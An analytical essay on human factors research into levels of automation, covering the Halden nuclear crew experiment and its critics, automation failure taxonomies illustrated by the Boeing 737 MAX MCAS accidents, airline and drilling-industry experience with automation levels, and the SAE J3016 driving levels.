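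It is also unclear how much this experiment shows about professional operators. The slides of *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describe the participants as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but a summary table later in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. The first description is more detailed and probably more accurate, since Jamieson and Skraaning offered it as a possible reason for the weak results. They added that participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the computerised procedures. A participant who did not use them would have worked at much the same degree of automation in every condition.

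### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The 2002 Halden experiment, which used licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, came closer to real work and became the main evidence in the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning used it to test the routine–failure trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020.

Eight crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, which lets out steam when the pressure gets too high. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, one manual and three using versions of the computerised procedures that took over progressively more. The order varied between crews so that practice would not favour any one condition. During the tests, a relief valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

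The trade-off predicted lower workload with more automation, but poorer situation awareness and a worse response to the stuck valve. The slides give these results:

| Measure | Statistical result | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect | No clear change |
| Task performance score | No significant effect | No clear change |
| Situation awareness questionnaire | F(3,63) = 2.68 | Better |
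| Workload | No significant effect | No clear change |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | F(3,63) = 14.69 | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop performance | F(3,63) = 5.12 | Worse |

Situation awareness changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this result the most weight. They reported an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.30, which means that the difference between conditions accounted for 30% of the variation that remained after the analysis excluded other known sources.

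The table prints an effect size of 0.30 beside F(3,63) = 2.68, but that F gives an overall effect size of (3 × 2.68)/(3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11. In a footnote to their 2018 reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had explained that 0.30 came from a linear contrast, which tests whether scores rise steadily from one condition to the next. The overall test checks only whether the four averages differ in some way. Both figures can be correct, and a linear contrast is reasonable here because the trade-off predicts a steady change. But a reader who sees 0.30 beside the overall F will think the overall effect was nearly three times as large as it was.

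The overall result is also borderline. With these numbers of conditions and observations, F has to reach about 2.75 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and it was 2.68. The slides round the p-value to 0.05.

Eight crews supplying one score each per condition would give 21 error degrees of freedom, not the 63 in F(3,63). The 63 would fit 24 operators, three from each crew, with an allowance for their different jobs. If the analysis did treat operators separately, it probably overstated the amount of independent evidence, because three people who work through the same events together are likely to give similar answers.

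Jamieson and Skraaning had added this experiment to the results from the 2014 meta-analysis and given situation awareness a Kendall's tau of +1. With four conditions, a tau of +1 requires all six pairs to differ significantly and in the same direction, which is very unlikely when the overall test is borderline. They may have treated the linear trend as enough to establish the whole order. If only the manual and most automated conditions had differed significantly, tau would have been about 0.41.

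Situation awareness scores did not fall as automation increased, so the result still does not support the trade-off. The scores probably rose, but the rise is less certain than the published effect size suggests.

### Whether the experiment tested the trade-off

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply published in the same journal issue as the experiment. Three of the four had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. They agreed that the meta-analysis had included too few professionals and welcomed the attempt to fill the gap, but they did not accept that the new results justified the claim that their model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

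Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the automation never failed. The trade-off concerns people who have relied on an automated system and then have to manage without it or notice that it is wrong. In this experiment, the valve failed but the procedure software kept working. Wickens and colleagues thought more automated help might well have made the crew better at handling a faulty valve, but that this would not test the trade-off.

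Suppose a logic error makes the software mark an open valve as closed. A crew that has let the software check valves all morning may accept this and move on, while a crew that checks each valve itself will probably notice that the pressure is still falling. But if the valve sticks and the software correctly reports it, the crew relying on the software may find out sooner. An experiment that includes only the correct report cannot show how a crew would respond to the false one.

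This objection succeeds against the finding on failure performance. It works less well against the finding on situation awareness, although Wickens and colleagues applied it to both. According to the trade-off, operators lose situation awareness while the automation is working, which is why they respond badly when it stops. The experiment should therefore have found lower awareness at higher degrees of automation whether or not the software ever failed, provided that it measured awareness properly. (Whether a working system attached to a faulty plant counts as failed automation became a dispute of its own in 2024.)

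Wickens and colleagues doubted that the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire measured the crews' situation awareness. It asked the crews after each scenario which plant measurements had been important. They pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They would have preferred to freeze the simulator and ask about current values. They also thought the answers partly reflected general knowledge of the plant.

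The valve example is convincing. A list of important measurements shows little about whether an operator knows what the plant is doing or what it will do next. The questionnaire might even have favoured higher automation. If the software drew attention to the measurements it was checking, an operator could have given better answers by reading the screen, without understanding the plant any better.

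The point about general knowledge is weaker, because the same crews worked in all four conditions and brought the same knowledge of the plant to each. That knowledge could have made their scores less sensitive, but it can't easily explain why the scores rose with automation.

In the 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the questionnaire, saying that its scores had changed with the scenario and that it had worked well in another Halden experiment, on teamwork. This shows that the questionnaire measures something that varies with the situation, but not that it measures what an operator needs to catch a mistake by the automation. So the experiment gives some evidence that professionals remain aware of which measurements matter, but little evidence about whether they keep track of the values.

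### What the operators reported

The crews' own ratings were consistent with the trade-off, and Jamieson and Skraaning marked them as support for it in their slides. As automation increased, the crews reported poorer cooperation with it and more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. The effect sizes were 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop performance. Both follow from the F values and are larger than the overall effect on situation awareness.

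The journal article gave the ratings little weight because the objective measures showed no loss of performance. Wickens and colleagues saw this as a bias against inconvenient data. They had a good case, since the article also claimed that its results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model". Ratings are arguably weak support, but they are still support, and they included the strongest statistical result in the experiment.

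The crews may have rated cooperation with the software as poor because it was new or its screens were badly designed. More automation meant more contact with the software, so these problems could have lowered the ratings at higher degrees of automation even if the crews followed the plant's behaviour well.

It is also possible that the operators noticed a real problem before it affected their performance. Experienced crews can often compensate for a poor arrangement for the length of an experiment by double-checking the software or talking to each other more. If these crews did so, one might expect them to have reported a higher workload at higher degrees of automation. They did not, but with only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

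### Eight crews and the problem of null results

Because the sample was small, the experiment may have missed real effects on the measures where it found none. Wickens and colleagues argued that researchers who claim there is no effect must first show that their experiment could have detected one. Jamieson and Skraaning had not reported the experiment's statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

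A rough calculation shows how limited that power was. Suppose a researcher compares how long crews take to respond to the stuck valve in the manual and most automated conditions. Some crews are 30 seconds slower with automation, others are 10 seconds faster, and these differences have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. With eight crews, the true average delay would have to be about 23 seconds for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment would usually miss a true delay of 10 seconds, which matters a good deal in some emergencies.

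Critics had suggested to Jamieson and Skraaning that differences between scenarios might have hidden the effects of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that other experiments in the same laboratory had used very similar methods and found the effects they anticipated. This is fair evidence that the laboratory can detect some effects with small numbers of crews. But statistical power depends on the size of the effect being tested, and the other experiments would have detected their effects only if those were large enough.

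The crews also had an advantage over operators in a real plant because they faced several failures in a single session, as in most experiments of this kind. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better at noticing later ones, because they have started to look for them.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the article had no measure of routine performance, a limitation the article acknowledged. Without one, the experiment could not show whether more automation brought these crews any benefit, so it could not weigh that benefit against the harm when automation fails. An experiment can still test the separate prediction that more automation makes failures worse, because that doesn't require measuring routine work.

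Oddly, Jamieson and Skraaning had classified the experiment differently in a 2018 table. There they entered its result for the main task as a zero under routine performance and left the column for failure performance empty. By 2020 they were presenting the main task as a test of failure performance and saying that they had not measured routine performance. The change suggests that even they did not find it obvious how a working procedure system and a stuck valve fit the model's categories.

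### The published answer

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in the same issue with *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion, and they said Wickens and colleagues had misrepresented them on one point. They saw no logical reason to treat null results as uninformative, particularly because they suspected any trade-off outside the laboratory was trivially small.

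Null results can be informative, depending on how precise they are. A designer can ignore a delay from automation that is almost certainly under two seconds, but she learns very little from an experiment that shows only that the effect is somewhere between 10 seconds faster and 25 seconds slower. Researchers could report such ranges for the existing experiments, or use Bayesian statistics to calculate how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a stated size. Eight crews may still be too few for a clear answer, but readers would know how uncertain the result was.

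The objections about the working software and the small sample are enough to reject the strong conclusion that the trade-off doesn't apply to professionals. The doubts about the questionnaire weaken the finding that automation improved the operators' situation awareness. The missing routine measure is a less serious problem. The operators' ratings are evidence for the trade-off, which better performance measures could confirm or explain away.

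None of the five objections shows that the trade-off holds in a control room. Wickens and colleagues accepted this and called the trade-off's application to real work "an open issue for further research". In doing so, they backed away considerably from treating the meta-analysis as general guidance for designers, which supports Jamieson and Skraaning's call for caution.

A better experiment would use more crews and introduce an error in the procedure software, perhaps by having it mark a step as complete when it was not. The error would occur only once, late in a long session, so that the crew had time to start trusting the software. The researchers would ask the crew about current plant values during the work, and measure both how fast it did routine tasks and how well it recovered from the error. Because each crew could be surprised only once, the experiment would need many licensed crews,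 and they are hard to recruit.

### A steam generator experiment from 2026

Nuclear researchers have continued to compare degrees of automation. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) based their scale of automation on a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing an event and acting on it. For example, an operator detects an alarm, learns that the water level in a steam generator is falling, works out why, chooses a response and carries it out. A designer can decide for each step whether the person or the computer does it.

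Researchers tested several automation schemes in a simulated steam generator control task. D7 ("consensual operation") and D8 ("high automation") had the best combined effectiveness. The researchers describe both as experimentally validated schemes that could improve plant safety and efficiency.

The result is encouraging for people who want to use degrees of automation in design, because it identifies particular arrangements that work rather than favoring more or less automation in general. But it is unclear from the abstract whether licensed operators took part. If the participants were engineering students, the study adds to a kind of evidence researchers already have plenty of. The abstract also describes no test in which the automation failed, so the scores may reflect only normal operation.

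If "consensual" has its usual meaning, the operator has to agree before the computer acts under D7. D8 presumably requires less of her. A plant designer deciding whether to keep the approval step would need separate results for speed and for how well informed the operator is, because two schemes may get the same combined score when one is faster and the other leaves the operator better informed.

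## Accident analysis and the dispute over what counts as automation failure

The routine–failure trade-off is partly a prediction about what happens when automation fails, so researchers can't test it until they agree on what a failure is. In the nuclear experiment, a relief valve stuck open while the procedure software kept running, and Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation had never failed. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that the stuck valve also stopped the software from moving to its next step. The experiment found no effect on the crews' performance, but it tested that part of the trade-off only if any loss of the software's help counts as a failure, rather than just a fault inside the software. Endsley, who otherwise defends the trade-off, agreed that the stuck valve was a fair example of automation failure.

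A narrow definition of automation failure is convenient for manufacturers. If a system did exactly what it was programmed to do, the manufacturer can say it didn't fail, even if the aircraft crashed.

A very broad definition has the opposite problem. Sebok and Wickens suggested in 2017 that any unexpected behaviour by the automation could count as a failure. Caldwell objected that this would include ordinary learning. Suppose a new operator starts an automatic pump and is surprised by a ten-second delay, because she doesn't know that the pump always waits for the pressure to settle. Under the broad definition, the delay counts as a failure until she reads the manual, even though the pump works the same way afterwards.

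### From accidents to failure mechanisms

Skraaning and Jamieson looked for a definition between these two in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024. They examined several airline accidents and grouped the mechanisms they found. They use "mechanism" to mean a characteristic pattern in how a system goes wrong, such as a sensor feeding bad data to an automatic function. They distinguish the mechanism from what triggered the event and from how the operators responded.

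Fifteen commentaries followed in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and Skraaning and Jamieson answered them in a rejoinder. There they sorted accidents that Randall Mumaw had collected for his commentary, including these four:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A single component or function stops working | Midwest Express 490: ice on an instrument removes the reliable airspeed reading |
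| Systemic automation failure | Sensors, logic and automatic functions work badly together | Air Transat 236: an active automatic system hides a component's failure |
| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design doesn't suit what people can notice, understand or control | Asiana 214: the automation enters an unexpected or hidden mode |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of training, workload or policy | Eastern 401: the crew switches off an automatic function by accident |

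Skraaning and Jamieson put the first three groups under the heading "automation-induced human performance challenges" and kept the last one separate.

The taxonomy's categories overlap. Asiana 214 also appears among the systemic failures, because the automation worked as intended in a situation it was not designed for. The iced instrument counts as an elementary failure, yet the taxonomy lists a faulty sensor as a systemic mechanism. Skraaning and Jamieson had been reluctant to write a taxonomy, and did so because the journal's reviewers and associate editor encouraged it. They wanted it to help experimenters invent more realistic failures, and it can do that even if some accidents fit two categories.

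### The 737 MAX in four groups

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, according to Gizmodo. Both involved MCAS, a system that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures this angle, called the angle of attack.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account among the commentaries of how MCAS worked. MCAS acted when the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the pilots had fully retracted the flaps. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as those conditions held.

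Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* reports that the left and right sensors on Lion Air flight 610 differed by about 20 degrees throughout the flight. The false reading did not trigger MCAS during take-off, because the flaps were still out, but it did affect other systems that used the same sensor. It made the captain's altitude reading more than 200 feet too low and his airspeed reading 13 knots too low, and it set off a low-speed warning and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. By the time MCAS began to push the nose down, the pilots were already trying to diagnose several apparent faults. Boeing's designers had expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim and follow the checklist for it.

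An analyst could put this accident in any of the four groups. The sensor was a single faulty component, so the accident began much like an elementary failure. It became systemic when the sensor's bad reading reached MCAS, the instruments and the warnings. Skraaning and Jamieson also connect the accident with a badly designed division of authority between people and automation, which they class as an interaction breakdown. MCAS could move the trim repeatedly based on a measurement that the pilots' instruments did not show. According to the preliminary findings that Gizmodo described, the crews had not been told enough about the system to override it reliably, which points to training and company policy.

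The taxonomy therefore doesn't sort accidents into separate categories very well here. It is more useful for designing experiments. A researcher could switch MCAS off without warning, feed one false reading to several displays, hide the conditions that trigger the system, or leave it out of the crew's training. These would be four different tests of how pilots cope with failure, and a crew that handled one easily might do badly in another.

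The aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash but landed, which is a further reason to separate the mechanism from its outcome.

### Overlapping definitions and blame

Shayne Loft asked how some of the groups of failures differed. Bad advice from a decision aid counts as an elementary failure if a programming error caused it, but as an interaction breakdown if the aid is generally unreliable. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that an elementary failure removes a capability of the automation, while an interaction breakdown reflects a weakness in how the designers planned its work with people. They added that designers usually intend hidden modes, however unwisely, but don't intend logic errors.

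This distinction is useful to an engineer with access to the design documents, but less so for predicting operators' behaviour, because an operator who receives wrong advice usually can't tell whether the designers intended the logic behind it. Endsley complained that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said they were already running simulator experiments on systemic failures to find out.

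Endsley also thought the taxonomy blamed operators for problems that designers and organisations had caused. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson point out, correctly, that most of the human and organisational entries already named causes such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload. But they had placed the whole group outside the heading for problems that automation induces, which made it easier to read the taxonomy as Endsley did. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot by leaning on the control column has made a slip, but the slip also depends on how much force the designers required to disconnect it.

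Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that the term "automation failure" directs accident investigators towards how engineers developed and tested the technology, while "human performance challenges" directs them towards the operator and her training. Neither term leads them to an airline or regulator that had known about the problem for years. Chiou suggested giving one case several labels, so that the people responsible for each part would have to meet and solve the problem together. Several labels suit the 737 MAX much better than one. She doubted that safety science needed a classification of failures to make progress, but thought one could help people test systems before use. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries in their classification to protect against misplaced blame.

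Van Paassen and colleagues proposed different classes, based on whether people can still achieve their goals. In their scheme, automation can fail even when every part works as designed. Their example is the 737 MAX that lost a door plug in January 2024. The flight deck door opened automatically when cabin pressure fell, as intended, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. They call this a design-induced failure, because the designers had not foreseen the situation. The other classes are basic failures of hardware, failures of coordination with people, and systemic failures, in which several functions interfere with each other. Systemic failures overlap with two of Skraaning and Jamieson's groups, so the boundary problem remains, though in a different place.

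Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, wanted human factors specialists to set aside the definition of failure and work on what the interface shows the crew. Among other things, it should show the automation's current goal, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. On Lion Air 610, that might have meant a clear message that the two sensors disagreed and that MCAS was using the bad one. Skraaning and Jamieson called this view unnecessarily limiting and argued that researchers should first find out which failures recur. One advantage of Mumaw's advice, though, is that designers can follow it without settling how to classify failures.

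### The nuclear experiment again

Much of Endsley's commentary concerned the earlier experiment with eight nuclear crews. She repeated the objections to its small sample and its situation awareness questionnaire, and added that Skraaning and Jamieson had not tested whether the order of conditions affected the results. The rejoinder is bad-tempered in places, and its answers vary in quality.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about sample size fairly well in their 2020 reply. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave the analysis a statistical power of 0.94. Automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes the null results harder to dismiss than they were with eight crews alone. But the reply doesn't give the effect size used to calculate power, so readers can't tell how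 small a delay the larger analysis would have detected.

They also answer Endsley's point that the confidence intervals for situation awareness overlapped. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference when the same people work in every condition. For example, if three crews score 40, 60 and 80 with manual procedures and 45, 65 and 85 with automated ones, the two sets of scores cover almost the same range even though every crew improved by 5 points. On order effects, they had randomised the order of conditions, which satisfies the design's requirements, but they concede that a more systematic arrangement would have been good practice.

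Their defence of the questionnaire is weaker. Endsley objected that crews completed it after the scenario, when they might have worked out what had happened. The rejoinder says that the stuck valve was a recurring problem. It appeared first in a test of 16 pilot valves that took about half an hour, then during a plant disturbance, and again after the reactor shut down automatically. These events gave the crews plenty to do, which answers Endsley's complaint that they had no competing tasks. But the crews also had three chances to learn which measurements mattered before they answered the questionnaire, although some never found the remedy of closing a second valve.

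Skraaning and Jamieson add that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure whose scores had correlated at about 0.5 with an established test of situation awareness in two studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure, but the questionnaire asks people to rate importance from memory, which is a different task from looking at the right display at the right time.

Endsley treated the trade-off as a matter of probability: more automation makes a poor response to failure more likely, so a few experiments that don't find the effect don't refute it. Skraaning and Jamieson treated it as a universal prediction that its defenders must either demonstrate in realistic settings or modify. Endsley's version is more plausible, but it needs an estimate of how much the probability rises and under what conditions, because without one no single experiment could count against it.

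Loft recommended using Bayesian statistics to settle what the null results mean. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose eight crews are on average 5 seconds slower with more automation, and the delay varies across crews with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The variance of the average is 20²/8, or 50. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Bayes factor for no delay against a 20-second delay is exp[(15² − 5²)/(2 × 50)], or about 7.4, which favours no delay quite clearly. Against a 10-second delay, however, the factor is exactly 1, because 5 seconds is halfway between the two predictions.

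The main concern raised in the rejoinder about Bayesian methods is that researchers' prior beliefs can be highly subjective, and the example shows that the choice of hypothesis matters. But researchers could report the Bayes factor for several delays and let readers choose the delay that matters in their plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's suspicion that any real-world effect is trivially small was also a prior belief.

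### What experimenters have tested

In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Of these, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes, 22 involved takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two were systemic failures, in which one bad input misleads several systems. The categories must overlap, since the counts add up to more than 93. Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested that experimenters nearly always used a sudden, unexplained loss of function. The counts contradict this for driving, but they support the broader complaint that experimenters use only a few kinds of failure, and hardly ever systemic ones.

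Loft added that experiments usually schedule a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in the field also learn when it is likely to fail. A driver may know that her lane-keeping system works poorly on wet roads at dusk, and take hold of the wheel before it fails. If anticipating failures protects experienced operators, random failures in a laboratory will exaggerate the trade-off for them. But the laboratory may understate the trade-off when a systemic failure is too unfamiliar for them to anticipate.

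Skraaning and Jamieson think the commentators agree on several points: the failures used in experiments lack variety and don't represent operational experience, systemic failures need more study, and detailed reviews of real events are a good way to discover mechanisms. They infer part of this agreement from the fact that no commentary defended current experimental practice. That is weak evidence, but several commentators explicitly asked for more realistic failures.

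They found little agreement on what a definition of automation failure is for. People need different things from it depending on whether they are designing systems, modelling operators or assigning blame, and they disagree about how many human and organisational factors to include. The original dispute over the trade-off, about whether the evidence and models are good enough to apply to real operations, also remains unresolved.

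### What accidents can show about levels

In testimony to Congress, Endsley cited a list of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines since 1972. These accidents show that experienced professionals sometimes respond badly when automation goes wrong, so the problem is not limited to students in laboratories. Investigators' reports also show the order of events in more detail than most experiments do, such as what happened in the minutes between the false reading and the first time MCAS pushed the nose down.

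A list of accidents can't show how often such accidents happen. Suppose one type of aircraft has had ten in 100 million flights, and a more automated type has had two in 10 million. The more automated type has twice the accident rate. Even a rate would leave out most of the failures that crews noticed and corrected, because those never became accidents. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, concludes from two decades of airline accidents that crews respond in a brittle way to opaque and ambiguous situations. That may be true, but accident records mostly cover crews who didn't recover.

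The trade-off is even harder to test with accidents, because it is a claim about how levels of automation compare. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, argues for it partly from the premises that automation can fail and that people may then respond poorly. Accidents are good evidence for both premises. But each accident happened at whatever level of automation the aircraft had, so it can't show whether the crew would have done better with less automation.

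Even the level of automation is unclear in the case of the 737 MAX. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the pilots were flying by hand, which is the lowest of the three levels that some aircraft operators recognise. But it moved the trim without asking the pilots, which belongs near the top of the ten-level scale. At Level 5 of that scale, MCAS would have needed their approval. They might have refused, but they might also have agreed to push the nose down, because the stick shaker was warning of a stall.

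After Boeing's redesign, MCAS acts only if the two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each high reading, according to van Paassen and colleagues. It still acts without the pilots' approval, so the redesign changed the conditions for acting but not the level of automation. To find out whether a lower level would have helped, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same false reading in a simulator, with some versions of MCAS requiring approval and others acting without it.

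## Experience with levels in cockpits, oil drilling and cars

The 737 MAX was hard to place on a scale of automation levels because one system moved the trim by itself while the pilots flew by hand. Airlines had run into a similar problem years earlier, when they used such levels in their instructions to pilots.

### Airlines that gave up their levels

The fullest account is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Kathy Abbott, David McKenney and Paul Railsback chaired the working group, which reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its members came from the regulator, airlines, manufacturers and universities. They studied accidents and incidents, and interviewed airlines and training organisations.

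Airlines gave pilots very different instructions about using automation. Some let pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. Several airlines started with rigid definitions of levels in a simple hierarchy. After training crews and flying with these definitions, several concluded that the aircraft had no such hierarchy, because pilots switch its automatic features on and off separately.

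Suppose an airline defines its levels by adding one feature at a time. It starts with hand flying, then adds the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer), the autothrottle (which sets engine power), the autopilot, and finally the flight management system (which works out the route). That makes five levels. But four features that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations, so 11 have no level, including steering by hand with only the autothrottle on. Some of the others would be useless or impossible in a particular aircraft, but airlines found that pilots did mix features in ways that no simple ranking described.

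The hierarchy also encouraged simple advice for emergencies. Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off and fly by hand until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simplistic. In some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the autothrottle on, so the pilot has one less thing to control while she works out what went wrong.

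The airlines that dropped their levels told pilots to choose the combination that suited the situation. In 2016, ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, recommended a similar approach in *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures*. The committee wanted policies to start from the aircraft's path and treat automation as one set of tools for managing it, because it worried that a policy about automation alone could shift responsibility for the path from the pilots to the machine.

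The FAA adopted much of this advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance that it lists as active. In one example, the aircraft is not descending as the pilot intended, so she switches the autopilot to a simpler mode in which she sets the rate of descent herself. An airline could call this moving down a level, but the pilot only needs to know which mode will return the aircraft to its intended path. The guidance still uses the word "levels", in its advice that pilots move smoothly between "combinations/levels" of automated systems.

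This is good evidence against using one ladder for a whole flight deck, because it comes from people who had trained crews with one. It is weaker evidence about design, because the airlines had changed only their policies for using aircraft, which the working group distinguished from manufacturers' policies for designing them. The group also didn't give the number of airlines or compare how well pilots flew under the old and new policies. The group included David Woods, who had criticized function allocation with Dekker in 2002, but also employees of Airbus and Boeing, so the finding is unlikely to be one critic's opinion.

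A defender of levels could give each feature its own level, much as the 2000 model does for each stage of a task. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply and thought that researchers who kept adding hierarchies would end up describing unique arrangements, with no general predictions to offer designers. This objection may matter less to an airline, whose pilots mainly need to know which combinations work, than to researchers who want to use levels to predict how pilots will behave.

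One airline had pilots fly precision approaches by hand, using a display in their line of sight, instead of letting the aircraft land itself. The airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that these pilots were more engaged and readier to fly a complicated go-around if they had to abandon the landing. This fits the routine–failure trade-off, but it is the airline's judgment of its own practice, with no measurements, and the display may have helped as much as the hand flying did.

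Regulators still classify automation when they consider aircraft design. The FAA's *Safety framework aircraft automation* draws on both levels and functional breakdowns for terms that separate what the automation does from what this means for the pilot. The FAA considers the distinction useful for deciding how dependable a system has to be and what qualifications its pilots need. A designer can use a classification for these purposes even if it predicts little about a pilot's workload.

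### A drilling workshop in 2014

Drilling engineers considered levels as a design aid, so their verdict bears more directly on the dispute among researchers. The account comes from Greg Jamieson, who attended a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop on drilling automation in September 2014 and described it in his 2018 reply to Kaber.

Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, told the workshop that the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing levels for five or six meetings. He went through the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy, then asked whether anybody found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

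Five or six meetings is a serious attempt to use an idea. But silence at a workshop is weak evidence, because some people may never have tried levels of automation and others may not have wanted to contradict the speaker. Jamieson and Skraaning also don't report the section's reasons, and those reasons would affect what a researcher should conclude.

Suppose software on a rig lifts the drill pipe while the driller controls the pumps. Fast lifting lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, and pumping fluid raises it. The designer has to decide how the software will learn that the driller has slowed the pumps, and whether the software or the driller should respond. Setting a level of automation for each task doesn't settle either question. If the engineers rejected levels because of problems like this, their experience supports the critics who want designers to start from interdependence,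 but if they only found the scales too vague to write software from, a more detailed scale might have satisfied them.

Jamieson and Skraaning brought the airline and drilling cases into the debate over Kaber's article. They were looking for practitioners who had rejected levels, and engineers who find a scale mildly helpful have little reason to say so at a workshop. Kaber also chose his evidence selectively, citing the adoption of levels for cars as a sign of their usefulness. Nobody in the exchange had surveyed a range of industries to find out how many had tried levels and kept them.

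### The six levels for cars

SAE International's standard for cars, J3016, grades a system by how much of the driving it does on a sustained basis. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained steering or speed control | Drives |
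| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times and takes over immediately when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions and brings itself to safety if it cannot continue | Nothing in those conditions |
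| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

A level applies to a feature while it is working, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. The most important boundary for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 up she no longer has to watch the road.

SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised the scale together in April 2021. The new edition replaced the one from June 2018 and kept all six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). A standards shop still listed SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) as the current edition in March 2026. ISO has since scheduled its own version for revision, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy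 and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. Remote support is an example of work that a level leaves out. A Level 4 taxi may have nobody in the driver's seat but still need someone in an office to tell it how to get past a blocked lane. One worker might support three cars at one Level 4 taxi service and thirty at another. Those workers would have very different jobs, and the second service would probably cope worse if many cars got stuck at once.

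The standard also excludes features that act only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking and some kinds of lane-keeping assistance. SAE International explained in the 2016 edition that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The 2021 edition also excludes systems that only warn the driver. A car at any level can have these features, but they don't affect its level.

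A car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road but has no other automation is at SAE Level 0, while one that holds its lane and speed for hours but has no emergency braking is at Level 2. A buyer who mistook the level for a safety rating might choose the wrong car for driving past a school. SAE never offered the levels as a safety rating, and excluding emergency braking makes sense for a scale of who is driving, but a regulator concerned with crashes needs other categories as well.

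SAE's reason for the exclusion may also be too simple. A warning can change what a driver does even though her official duties stay the same. Flight instructors described a similar effect to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. During simulator training, instructors sometimes left it in a mode that reported nearby traffic but didn't tell pilots how to avoid it. Crews commonly failed to avoid another aircraft even when it was clearly visible, and the instructors thought that training had taught them to wait for the instruction. The system had never done any of the flying. Drivers could come to rely on emergency braking in a similar way, although the instructors' recollections are not evidence of how often drivers do.

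### From vocabulary to regulation

SAE presents the levels only as a classification, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted them as its standard categories for automated vehicles. In 2020, Canellas and Haga reported that Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Since carmakers assign the level according to their own design intent, a carmaker could keep a system at Level 2 and avoid regulation in those states by declaring that the driver must supervise, even if many drivers didn't.

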